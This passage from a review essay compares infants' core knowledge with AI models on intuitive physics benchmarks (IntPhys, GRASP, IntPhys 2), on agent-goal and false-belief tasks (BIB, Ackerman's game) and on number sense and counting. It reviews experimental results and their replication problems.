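| IntPhys | Permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
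| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training made no significant difference to V-JEPA's performance on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel-lab, on collisions or colour constancy in GRASP, or on gravity in InfLevel-lab. These results do not follow the order in which infants develop. V-JEPA did best on support, which infants judge well only at about six months, and failed on solidity, which they grasp by four months at the latest. Its short input window can explain the InfLevel-lab failures, because the model has to remember an earlier shot showing, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and it processes only three or four seconds at a time. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate caused the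 failure on solidity in GRASP.

### A flaw in IntPhys

The IntPhys scores now look much less impressive. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that the joins in the impossible clips are detectable. Each original clip has its own faint noise, one or two grey levels out of 255, and the noise changes at the join. They wrote a program that has no concept of objects or motion. It finds the frame where two paired clips first differ and picks the clip whose background changes more at that frame as the impossible one. It scored 99.8 per cent.

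They then repaired the clips by copying pixels from one version to the other wherever the two were almost identical, which makes the noise continuous without changing the physical event. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two later versions of V-JEPA and of AVJ-WM, the team's world model, which learns from video and sound. The human scores, which Garrido and colleagues took from Riochet's team, are for the original clips. The noise is too faint to have helped people much, so their scores can be roughly compared with the models' scores.

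| | Original, all | Repaired, all | Repaired, permanence | Repaired, shape | Repaired, continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (H) | 87.3 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 52.6 | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (G) | 92.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 73.6 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 81.6 |
| People (original clips) | 81.0 | – | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.0 |

The models still score above chance. They match or exceed people on continuity, where people found the clips hard, but trail them on permanence and shape. Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not test the original V-JEPA on the repaired clips, but its 98 per cent score is no longer good evidence of physical knowledge. Comparing V-JEPA with untrained networks could not have exposed the flaw, because a network may become sensitive to such noise only through training.

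The same problem affects the claim that V-JEPA needs little data. A version trained on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70 per cent on every IntPhys principle, but it was tested on the original clips. Its training also repeated each video about two thousand times, for a total equivalent to 30 years of footage. The GRASP and InfLevel-lab results do not depend on the IntPhys joins. Of these, the permanence result on InfLevel-lab is the better evidence, because GRASP has biases that let even untrained networks score above chance.

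### What raises the error

A model can also get pairs right because one kind of motion is harder to predict than another. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this simpler explanation on V-JEPA 2 in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, much as Bogartz and colleagues had done for the drawbridge experiment. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and either stopped it at platform height or let it keep falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap.

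V-JEPA 2 made larger errors on average when the ball stopped, in both settings. Its error therefore depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the movement was possible. If Hristov and colleagues had used only the gap, the model would have appeared to understand support. When they set one error threshold for calling a clip impossible, the model correctly classified 81 per cent of clips over the gap and 27 per cent on the platform. It wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of all clips that showed possible events.

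Appearance also affects prediction error. In another set of videos, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2, while repeating one still frame usually raised it. *LeWorldModel*, a 2026 paper on a small model that predicts the effects of actions, reports higher error when objects teleport in three simple simulated environments. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes also raise the model's error.

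Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the extra error occurs where the violation does. They marked the relevant frames and patches and scored them separately. On PLATO's test set, the result for one small V-JEPA changed on 43 of 150 pairs when they scored only the marked patches instead of the whole picture. In 19 of those pairs, the model was right on the whole picture but wrong on the marked patches. The original large V-JEPA did better under the narrower measure, and its accuracy on continuity rose from about 68 to 73 per cent. On directional inertia, all four models they tested scored below 50 per cent on both measures.

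A video model may hold some physical information that does not affect its prediction error. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations, and it distinguished possible from impossible events in unfamiliar scenes 58 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for VideoMAEv2's representations. The difference between what a model represents and what its prediction error shows is like the gap between competence and performance, but at 58 per cent accuracy that difference is small.

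### Harder scenes

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made *IntPhys 2*, a harder benchmark, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on the first IntPhys. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds, with realistic lighting and backgrounds, and objects stay out of view for longer. In many videos, the camera turns away and back. The benchmark tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

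Three adults rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), after watching ten plausible examples. Their majority verdict was right for 96.4 per cent of the main set. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 per cent, and the best multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6. Accuracy by principle, in per cent, was as follows, with the fixed camera first and the moving camera second:

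| Principle | V-JEPA 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 59.6 / 57.4 | 64.4 / 58.8 | 100.0 / 99.3 |
| Immutability | 55.8 / 58.7 | 59.6 / 64.0 | 97.1 / 90.4 |
| Continuity | 57.7 / 75.0 | 54.8 / 55.2 | 99.0 / 94.4 |
| Solidity | 46.2 / 58.5 | 55.8 / 56.4 | 96.2 / 95.2 |

Even these low scores overstate the models' ability. Bordes and colleagues reported the best result from many settings for each column, and the groups are small enough for chance to affect the scores. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a scene as correct only if the model rates both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones, which random guessing would achieve one time in six.

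Success on simple synthetic clips did not carry over to IntPhys 2. Scenes with fixed cameras were no easier for V-JEPA 2, so camera movement alone does not explain the drop. Bordes and colleagues point to the greater demand on memory, which is plausible for models that process a few seconds at a time. The human baseline comes from adults, and nobody knows whether a four-month-old would notice the impossible events in these videos. A model could therefore fail IntPhys 2 and still have the expectations that infants show with a ball and a shelf.

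### Multimodal models catch up

Early multimodal models did poorly even without hidden objects. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed five of them 100 photographs of wooden block towers and asked whether each tower was stable. They first asked for the background colour and the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, to check whether the models could read the picture. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did fairly well on the colours, but only GPT-4V judged stability significantly better than chance (p = 0.028), and with five models tested, one such result could easily be luck. Weak image processing therefore explains some of the failures but not all. People were right only 65.6 per cent of the time, so even human performance was not far above chance.

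By late 2026, multimodal models were scoring much higher on IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite 77.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 per cent for Google's Gemini-4 Argon, from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. The video predictors they tested themselves, including V-JEPA 2, scored only 47 to 54 per cent on the easier task of comparing pairs. The gap between the best multimodal model and people has therefore fallen from 41 points to 19 in under two years. Some of this gain could come from training on the main set, whose answers are public.

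The remaining weakness seems to lie more in following changes over time than in knowing what objects do. *WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 multimodal models on four-option questions about how scenes change. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 65.8 per cent, compared with 92.3 for people. It scored 81.9 per cent on questions about how a physical event would turn out, compared with 93.3 for people. It scored 27.0 per cent, barely above guessing, when it had to pick the frames just before and after a given one, while people scored 91.7.

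Fan and colleagues also trained a small model on such questions, which raised its accuracy from 26 to 89 per cent. Accuracy was almost the same on types of scene that were not in its training data. When they altered the layout or appearance of the starting scene, however, accuracy was only 38 per cent. The model had evidently learned the usual effects of actions better than it had learned to work out an action's effect in a particular scene.

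Villar-Corrales and colleagues found a similar limit with a game of cups. A model first learns from examples which sound goes with which movement. It then hears a series of sounds and chooses which of two pictures shows where the cups and the hidden ball end up. People were right 84 per cent of the time, and no model did better than chance. Infants could not do this task either, since it requires more than remembering that the ball exists.

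Video generators may hold more physical information than their output suggests. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the internal states of three generators reached roughly 55 to 68 per cent on IntPhys 2, about the same as for models built to analyse video. Such a classifier can only show that the information is there, but the generator may not use it. Physics-IQ tests the output itself. It compares a generated continuation with a recording of the real experiment and uses a second recording to allow for natural variation. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) revised the prompts and scoring, partly because movement unrelated to the experiment affected the results.

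### Learned or built in?

Garrido and colleagues concluded that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. V-JEPA has no built-in concept of an object, and untrained copies do about as well as guessing, so any understanding of object permanence must come from training. The results on filmed scenes support this, though with a score of 72 per cent the model is far from reliable.

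A nativist can reply that the training task already contains the important assumption. V-JEPA has to predict an abstract description of what it cannot see, which favours things that last over details that come and go. Its usual training also masks the same region for the whole clip, so it is constantly trained to fill in what is hidden. VideoMAEv2 learns in a similar way but predicts pixels, and it did much worse. When Garrido and colleagues masked random patches instead, V-JEPA's accuracy fell by only about 5 points. But they used the original IntPhys clips, and Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not test pixel predictors on the repaired ones. It is unclear how much the training task contributes until someone repeats these comparisons on the repaired clips.

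A preference for predictable things, even if it contributes a lot, is much less than a built-in concept of solid, lasting objects. It is closer to the general constraint on learning that Elman and colleagues proposed, from which detailed knowledge develops. V-JEPA supports the empiricist view that such knowledge can be learned, but only for permanence, continuity and perhaps support. Its failure on solidity leaves open whether watching video is enough. Su, LeGris and colleagues found in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) that a V-JEPA trained on over a million hours of video did no better on IntPhys 2 than versions trained on a few hundred hours, and suggested that models may also need information about their own actions.

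GPT-6 Astra's score is a stronger challenge to the prediction that models will keep lagging on early skills. It suggests that a large general model can acquire much of this knowledge without PLATO's object masks. However, its training, like GPT-5's, may have included material aimed at these skills. None of these results shows whether infants learn their expectations or start with them, because a machine that learns something from video shows only that it can be learned.

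## Goals, beliefs and helping: infants and machines as observers of agents

Infants look longer when someone reaches for an unexpected toy, much as they do when a ball seems to pass through a shelf. Fairly good evidence suggests that they expect agents to pursue particular objects and take short routes to them. The evidence that they follow other people's false beliefs, or prefer helpful characters, has weakened because large replications did not find the expected results. Neural networks trained on animations missed a kind of goal that 11-month-olds recognise, whereas language models correctly answer questions about false-belief stories that most three-year-olds get wrong. Together, these results seem to reverse the order in which children develop these abilities, though they come from very different machines.

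### Goals, routes and effort

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and ignored a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. Nine-month-olds, and infants of five or six months, looked longer when the hand went left again and took the bear than when it went right for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy, wherever it was. A simpler explanation is that they had come to associate the hand with the ball. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, treats the result as a foundation for research on how infants understand actions they cannot yet perform.

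In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds expect agents to act efficiently. The infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle made the same jump, which was now unnecessary, than if it went straight. Other infants, who had seen the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start, showed no expectation about what it would do next. The first group therefore seems to have linked the jump to the obstacle.

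When an agent goes further or works harder to reach one object, infants also appear to infer both that the agent prefers that object and how much the agent values it. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Shari Liu, Spelke and two others for this. An association between the agent and the object would not explain the inference, because the infant has to take the agent's effort into account.

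### False beliefs

To attribute a false belief, an observer has to keep what someone else thinks separate from what is true. In the standard test, a child watches a story acted out with dolls. One character hides a toy and leaves, and a second character moves it. The child is then asked where the first character will look. Four-year-olds usually name the original hiding place, but most three-year-olds name the toy's actual location.

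*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) tested infants without requiring them to speak. The 56 infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. The toy then stayed there, moved to a yellow box, or moved and came back, but the actor saw only some of these moves. Depending on the condition, she therefore had a true or false belief that the toy was in the green box or the yellow box. She then reached into one of the boxes. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she did not believe the toy to be (p < 0.0001 for the overall pattern).

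The four conditions exclude several simple rules that infants might use, such as that people search where a toy really is or where they searched last. Onishi and Baillargeon acknowledged that infants could still be using the rule that people search where they last saw the toy. They preferred to explain the result by beliefs, partly because infants in their other experiments seemed to succeed even when the actor had to work out the location from clues. The groups were also small, with seven infants for each combination of belief and reach, and each infant saw only one test event.

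A second influential experiment, by Victoria Southgate and colleagues in 2007, recorded where toddlers looked before an agent acted. According to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, most of the 20 toddlers looked towards the place where the agent falsely believed a ball to be. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two failed attempts to replicate this result. In one of them, 25-month-olds looked equally at the two doors by one measure and more at the wrong door by another.

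Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate (2018) defended early belief understanding in *Invited Commentary*. They counted over 30 published reports in its favour, using 11 methods, and blamed many of the failed replications on changes in procedure or on inattentive children. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), who had carried out many of the failed replications, replied in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that some successful studies had changed the procedure in similar ways. They added that Baillargeon and her former students had produced 11 of the 15 publications that used violation-of-expectation tests, and that many null results had stayed unpublished.

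The results can depend heavily on the analysis. Baillargeon re-examined a failed replication using only the first ten seconds of looking, and found the expected pattern when the actor's belief was false. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues applied the same cut-off to the trials in which the belief was true, and only 14 of 26 children looked longer at the unexpected event. They also describe a study in which infants still looked in the original pattern when a toy crane replaced the actor, although adults did not think the crane had beliefs. Infants may be using a simpler rule, or they may attribute beliefs too freely. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew whether the original findings were true.

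The ManyBabies Consortium, which runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories, then tested the simpler question of whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows something (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, including Baillargeon, 2025, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*). The looks of 703 adults differed as predicted, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. Toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions, so the method can work at that age. The study did not test false beliefs, and it measured anticipation instead of looking time after the event, so it does not directly contradict Onishi and Baillargeon. But it makes early belief tracking harder to treat as established.

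### Preference for helpers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer characters who help to characters who hinder. In a typical version, one character pushes a climber up a hill, another pushes it back down, and the infant reaches for one of them. The ManyBabies consortium tested this preference in 37 laboratories, and the results did not support it. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include Hamlin, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that it is hard to tell whether infants lack the preference, the procedure was unsuitable, or the COVID-19 pandemic affected the results. The consortium's first project, in 67 laboratories, did confirm that infants prefer the melodic speech adults use with babies.

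Unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain at least one smaller failure to replicate. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, yet only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. However, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked more at helpers in a task that did not require reaching. It suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single forced choice, and that its ball story may produce a stronger effect than the hill story. The preference may be real, but it is too uncertain to use as a standard for machines.

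### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) to give infants and machines the same test, mainly about agents' goals and efficiency. It uses short silent animations, seen from above, in which an agent, drawn as a simple shape, moves around a grid. Eight videos first show how the agent behaves, and a test video then shows something expected or unexpected.

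In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The main experiment included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each task. The table shows whether the infants looked longer at the unexpected event and whether the networks had higher prediction error for it.

| Task | Opening videos | Unexpected event | Infants | Networks |
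|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | The objects swap places and the agent goes to the other one | Surprised (p = 0.049) | Not surprised; one network expected the old place |
| Several agents | The agent goes to the same object in varying places | The same agent, not a new one, goes to the other object | No reliable difference (p = 0.071) | No difference |
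| Blocked goal | The agent goes to the same object in varying places | It goes to the other object although its usual one is within reach | No difference (p = 0.891) | One network surprised |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes a short route round obstacles | It takes the same route when a shorter one has opened up | Surprised (p = 0.008) | Surprised |
| Inefficient agent | The agent makes detours with nothing in its way | It goes on making detours | No reliable difference (p = 0.119) | No difference |
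| Tool | The agent uses a key to remove a barrier and reach an object | It fetches the key when the barrier is no longer in the way | No difference (p = 0.853) | Surprised, but only if the barrier was absent |

One network predicted the next frame of the video, and the other two predicted the agent's next movement. Each condensed the opening videos into a summary of the agent and used it to make predictions in the test. The networks had first trained on thousands of similar animations, all showing expected behaviour. In some, the agent travelled to a lone object, and in others it repeatedly chose one of two objects right beside it. To pass the goal task, a network had to learn from the first type that agents travel and from the second that they prefer particular objects, and then combine the two.

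None of the networks did this. On the full benchmark, which includes many more videos than the infants saw, Gandhi and colleagues report scores of 26, 48 and 48 per cent on the goal task, where guessing gives 50. The lowest-scoring network had learned to predict that the agent would go to the old location. The other two usually predicted that it would go to the closer object. The networks did much better on efficiency, averaging 83 to 89 per cent, but predicting short routes does not require identifying which object an agent wants.

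The infant results are less decisive than this contrast suggests. The goal result only just reached significance, although an earlier group of 24 infants had reacted the same way (p = 0.040). Stojnić and colleagues also say that infants, unlike the networks, expect efficiency even from an agent that has been inefficient. Their evidence is that they found no significant difference between the two efficiency tasks, which is weak because the infants' reaction to the inefficient agent was not itself significant. The clearest difference between infants and networks is therefore on one of the six tasks.

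Their overall measure of similarity supports the same conclusion. They calculated how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants', and the distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical observer with no expectations came closer, at 0.143. The networks were clearly unlike infants, but the infants had shown little reaction on most tasks. The task design may partly explain their weak reactions. For example, the key was unfamiliar to them, whereas infants in earlier studies understood tools that they knew or had handled.

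AGENT, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues introduced in 2021, also covers goals and efficient movement, and it adds a comparison with adults. It is an easier test of generalisation because its training scenes are more like its test scenes than BIB's are. A network that predicts movements scores higher on AGENT than on BIB, and Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the closer match. The networks may therefore have failed on BIB partly because they could not transfer what they had learned to a new arrangement.

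Shu and colleagues also proposed a program that assumes agents plan rationally and works backwards from their actions to their goals. Like PLATO's object masks, this assumption builds in part of what infants seem to know. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies a related approach to BIB. Stojnić and colleagues note that such programs are difficult to use on video because it does not come with labels for the agents and objects in it.

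### Language models and stories about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what oneself and others know, believe and intend. Language models do well on the standard verbal test of it, the false-belief task. In 2024, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of these tasks, and James Strachan and colleagues found that it performed at or above human level on a wider range of tests.

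These scores may overstate what the models can do, because their training data include many stories about mistaken characters and probably the tests themselves. In 2023 Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the test stories could make models fail. For instance, if a mislabeled container is transparent, a character can see what is inside, but a model may still answer that the character believes the label. Concept Hacking exposes this kind of shortcut in pictures.

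Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. They object that the tests require a model to predict what someone will do, but not to adapt its own behaviour accordingly. People who can predict behaviour can usually adapt to it, so the distinction matters less in tests of people. The models did much worse when they had to apply such predictions in a repeated game.

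*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on how they use their knowledge of other minds. The model plays a text game with a teammate and two opponents. It reads a description of players entering and leaving a room while objects move between containers, and learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can pass, or it can take a half-point penalty to ask another player for information or tell a player something.

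When the teammate has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell the teammate if someone changed the contents while the teammate was outside, and pass if the teammate saw everything. In the self-knowledge task, the model itself has to answer, and if it left the room while others were still inside, it should ask. The remaining tasks involve distinguishing true beliefs from false ones and teammates from opponents. Always choosing the same action would score 50 per cent. Ten people did well on all four tasks.

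When models had to choose an action without writing out reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Several newer models matched people on the tasks about other players, but none was clearly above chance on self-knowledge. Ackerman then varied the test for small groups of models, still without reasoning. The table gives each group's average accuracy in per cent.

| What the model has to judge | Standard game | Game with each player's knowledge listed | Direct question about the scenario |
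|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| The teammate's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 (false beliefs only) |

The models could evidently follow the rules, since they did well when given a list of who knew what. They also named the content of a false belief almost perfectly but often failed to act on the difference between a true belief and a false one, which supports the complaint that verbal questions alone overstate the skill. There is also some evidence that models really tracked what players knew and believed. Extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect on the models that did well, while extra changes in what players knew or believed made those models less accurate.

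The weak self-knowledge scores may partly reflect the scoring rule. A player loses half a point for asking and gains one for a correct answer, so asking raises its expected score only if it thinks its information is probably out of date. A model that considers a change unlikely is right to pass. But the average was still only 61.5 per cent on the direct questions, which had no such trade-off. Scores on these varied widely, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash at 77.5.

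Reasoning removes much of the problem. The best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks when they could write out their thoughts first, often by restating the events and working through what each player knew. The deficit therefore appears when these models must answer in a single step, and the evidence for it comes from one game described in text. This deficit also fits the core knowledge prediction badly, because Ackerman cites evidence that children recognise this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five.

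### Does the reversal hold?

The apparent reversal comes from comparing different models. The networks that missed a simple goal had learned from animations of moving shapes, while the models that solved belief problems had learned from enormous amounts of text. The difference in results could come from their input and training, so it doesn't necessarily mean that beliefs are easier than goals for AI in general.

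The models' success with false beliefs may count against the core knowledge prediction, depending on when children begin to understand false beliefs, which is disputed. If 15-month-olds already understand them, then language models are good at an early skill that they should lack. If children don't understand them until about age four, the models' success is easier to reconcile with a lag confined to the earliest skills. The replications have made the later age more plausible but have not established it.

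Goal attribution is a better test because the infant evidence is firmer. Multimodal models look stronger on it than BIB's networks, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 did slightly better than adults on CoreCognition's questions about intentions. But general knowledge may help with those questions, whereas in BIB a shape's goal can be inferred only from how it moves. GPT-5.4 had difficulty putting video frames in order, which suggests that multimodal models could still struggle to infer goals from movement.

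It is unclear whether the best multimodal models of 2026 would recognise the goals in BIB's videos. Giving them the same episodes as video and as written lists of positions would help explain any failure. A model that succeeded only with the lists would have trouble following movement, while one that failed with both would be missing something that infants seem to grasp in their first year.

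## Number: from telling quantities apart to counting

Infants can roughly estimate the size of a large set and keep track of about three separate objects, but they cannot count. Children learn exact counting slowly and usually master it at around four. Most number errors reported in multimodal models are failures of exact counting, so they are weak evidence that the models lack an infant's number sense. Many models seem to register roughly how many things are in a picture but still give the wrong number. Sometimes they lose track of a large set, and sometimes they answer based on how a familiar object usually looks.

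### Telling 8 from 16

Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed 16 infants pictures of either 8 or 16 dots until they lost interest, then alternated new pictures of 8 and 16 dots. Larger sets usually cover more area or look denser, and infants might respond to that instead of number, so the researchers matched the total dot area and brightness of the first pictures, on average, and the dot size and density of the test pictures. The infants looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds and at the old one for 4.7 (p < 0.05). Another 16 infants, tested with 8 and 12 dots, showed no reliable preference.

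The groups were small, but later results fit the same pattern. In *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants*, Xu and Arriaga (2007) found that ten-month-olds could tell 8 from 12 but not 8 from 10. Hyde and Spelke (2010) put the limit at a ratio of 3:4 for preschool children and 7:8 for adults.

Psychologists attribute these results to an approximate number system that follows Weber's law, by which the difficulty of a comparison depends on the ratio between the two quantities. In a standard model, a set of n objects produces an internal estimate that varies around n with a standard deviation of w × n. The number w is the Weber fraction, and a smaller w means a sharper number sense. An observer comparing sets of a and b objects picks the larger with probability

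Φ( |a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For 8 and 16, the expression in brackets is 8 / 17.9w, or 0.447/w. For 16 and 32 it is 16 / 35.8w, which is again 0.447/w. Doubling both sets doubles the difference between them, but it also doubles the noise. If w were 0.5, an observer would be right 81 per cent of the time on either pair, and 71 per cent of the time on 8 against 12.

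### Keeping track of three crackers

The ratio rule fails for small sets of hidden objects. In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) let infants of 10 and 12 months watch an experimenter put crackers one at a time into two tall containers. Each infant then chose once, by crawling to one of the containers.

| Crackers | Ratio | Infants who chose the larger number |
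|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1:2 | 26 of 32 |
| 2 or 3 | 2:3 | 26 of 32 |
| 3 or 4 | 3:4 | 13 of 28 |
| 2 or 4 | 1:2 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 or 6 | 1:2 | 6 of 16 |

The infants failed whenever one container held more than three crackers, even with 2 against 4, which should be easier than 2 against 3 under Weber's law. They wanted the extra food, since 13 of 16 chose six crackers over three when both sets stayed in view. Feigenson and colleagues concluded that infants keep a separate mental record, or "object file", for each hidden object and can hold about three.

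Such a system does not represent number itself. When one container held a huge cracker and the other held two small ones that together had half its area, 12 of 16 infants chose the huge one (p < 0.08). When the total area was equal, only 6 of 16 chose two crackers over one. Hyde and Spelke note that six-month-olds fail to tell one dot from two in displays that control for area, although they can tell 8 from 16. Xu and Spelke suggested that infants treat a few things as individuals and many things as a set, and that only a set has a number.

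### Wynn's addition experiment

In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds can add and subtract. Some infants saw a screen come up to hide a Mickey Mouse doll, then saw a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Other infants saw a hand take one of two dolls away, and they looked longer if two remained. Wynn concluded that humans are born with arithmetical abilities.

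Wynn's result was significant only on a one-sided test, as Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) points out. Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated it in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, but Ann Wakeley and colleagues found no effect. Wynn (2000) replied in *Findings of Addition and Subtraction in Infants Are Robust and Consistent* that the evidence was stronger than they implied. In *Babies and Math*, Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017) combined 12 studies with a total of 550 infants and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. They thought that moderate publication bias was likely but that some effect would remain after correcting for it.

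The effect is therefore probably real, but infants may not be doing arithmetic. In both of Wynn's conditions, the wrong outcome matches what the infant saw before the screen went up, so a preference for the familiar would produce the same looking times. Some later experiments found signs of this preference, but two others gave infants extra exposure to the displays and still got Wynn's result. Familiarity also cannot explain why infants in her follow-up looked longer at three dolls than at two after seeing one doll added to another, though a preference for displays with more objects could.

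Object files explain most of the results without assuming that infants do arithmetic. An infant who keeps a record for each hidden doll would notice when the dolls and records don't match. In one study, infants reacted only if the first doll was on the stage before the screen went up, which suggests that they were updating a mental picture of particular objects. But Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, wrote that new data from Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks challenged the idea that infants update a hidden set at all.

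### How children learn to count

Neither system can represent exactly seven. The approximate system does not clearly distinguish seven from six or eight, and the small-set system can represent only up to three or four items. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey argued that children build the concept of exact number from the small-set system and the list of counting words.

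On Carey's account, a two-year-old first learns "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless sequence, like a rhyme. A child who has learned what "one" means hands over one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for any other number. Over the next year or more, the child learns "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", by linking each word to a remembered set of that many individuals. Eventually the child notices that moving to the next word in the list means adding one object, and extends this rule to every number word it can recite. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

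Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel proposed in 1978 that children start with the principles of counting, such as giving each object exactly one number word and taking the last word as the total. Children learn number words slowly, one at a time, which favours Carey's account. But Kathryn Davidson and colleagues reported in 2012 that many children who can count out a set do not yet know that the next number word means exactly one more, so grasping this general rule may follow learning to count rather than cause it.

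On either account, accurate counting takes practice. Children skip objects or count them twice in large or untidy sets, and do better when they point. Counting also depends on culture, since people without a list of number words, such as the Pirahã, estimate the size of larger sets. A typical three-year-old cannot accurately count twenty objects, so a model that miscounts them is failing at a task that is also too hard for a child of that age.

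### Number sense in networks

Networks can become sensitive to number without being trained on it. In 2012 Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi found number-sensitive units in a network that had only learned to reproduce pictures of scattered shapes. In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues showed dot patterns to a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and found units that responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots. Something like the approximate number system may develop as a by-product of learning to process images, although finding such units does not show that the network uses number for anything.

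Multimodal models also seem to carry more information about quantity than their answers show. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal states of four small open models shown one to nine objects. Most types of probe recovered the true count well, often when the model's answer was wrong. Shifting the internal state towards the true count made answers more accurate, while random shifts made them less accurate. The researchers needed to know the right answer to choose the shift, so this result is evidence about the mechanism and not a practical fix. They also trained a detector of likely errors, and asking the model again when the detector flagged an answer raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points.

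In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to find where counting breaks down. They trained a small model to count characters in text up to 99 but black stones on a Go board only up to 49. It was always right on boards with up to 49 stones and always wrong on those with 50 to 99, though it had learned those number words from the text task. The researchers could still use a probe to identify which positions held a black stone. They added up the probe's answers themselves, so this shows that the network represents each stone, not that it represents the total. Better evidence for a total is that the model could determine whether a board and a string of characters had the same number, with over 70 per cent accuracy for much of the range from 50 to 99. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model fails to connect quantity with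 number words, a step that also takes children years.

Models also have difficulty counting items in text. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when seven language models miscounted words in a list, a probe recovered the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time.

### Counting with and without tools

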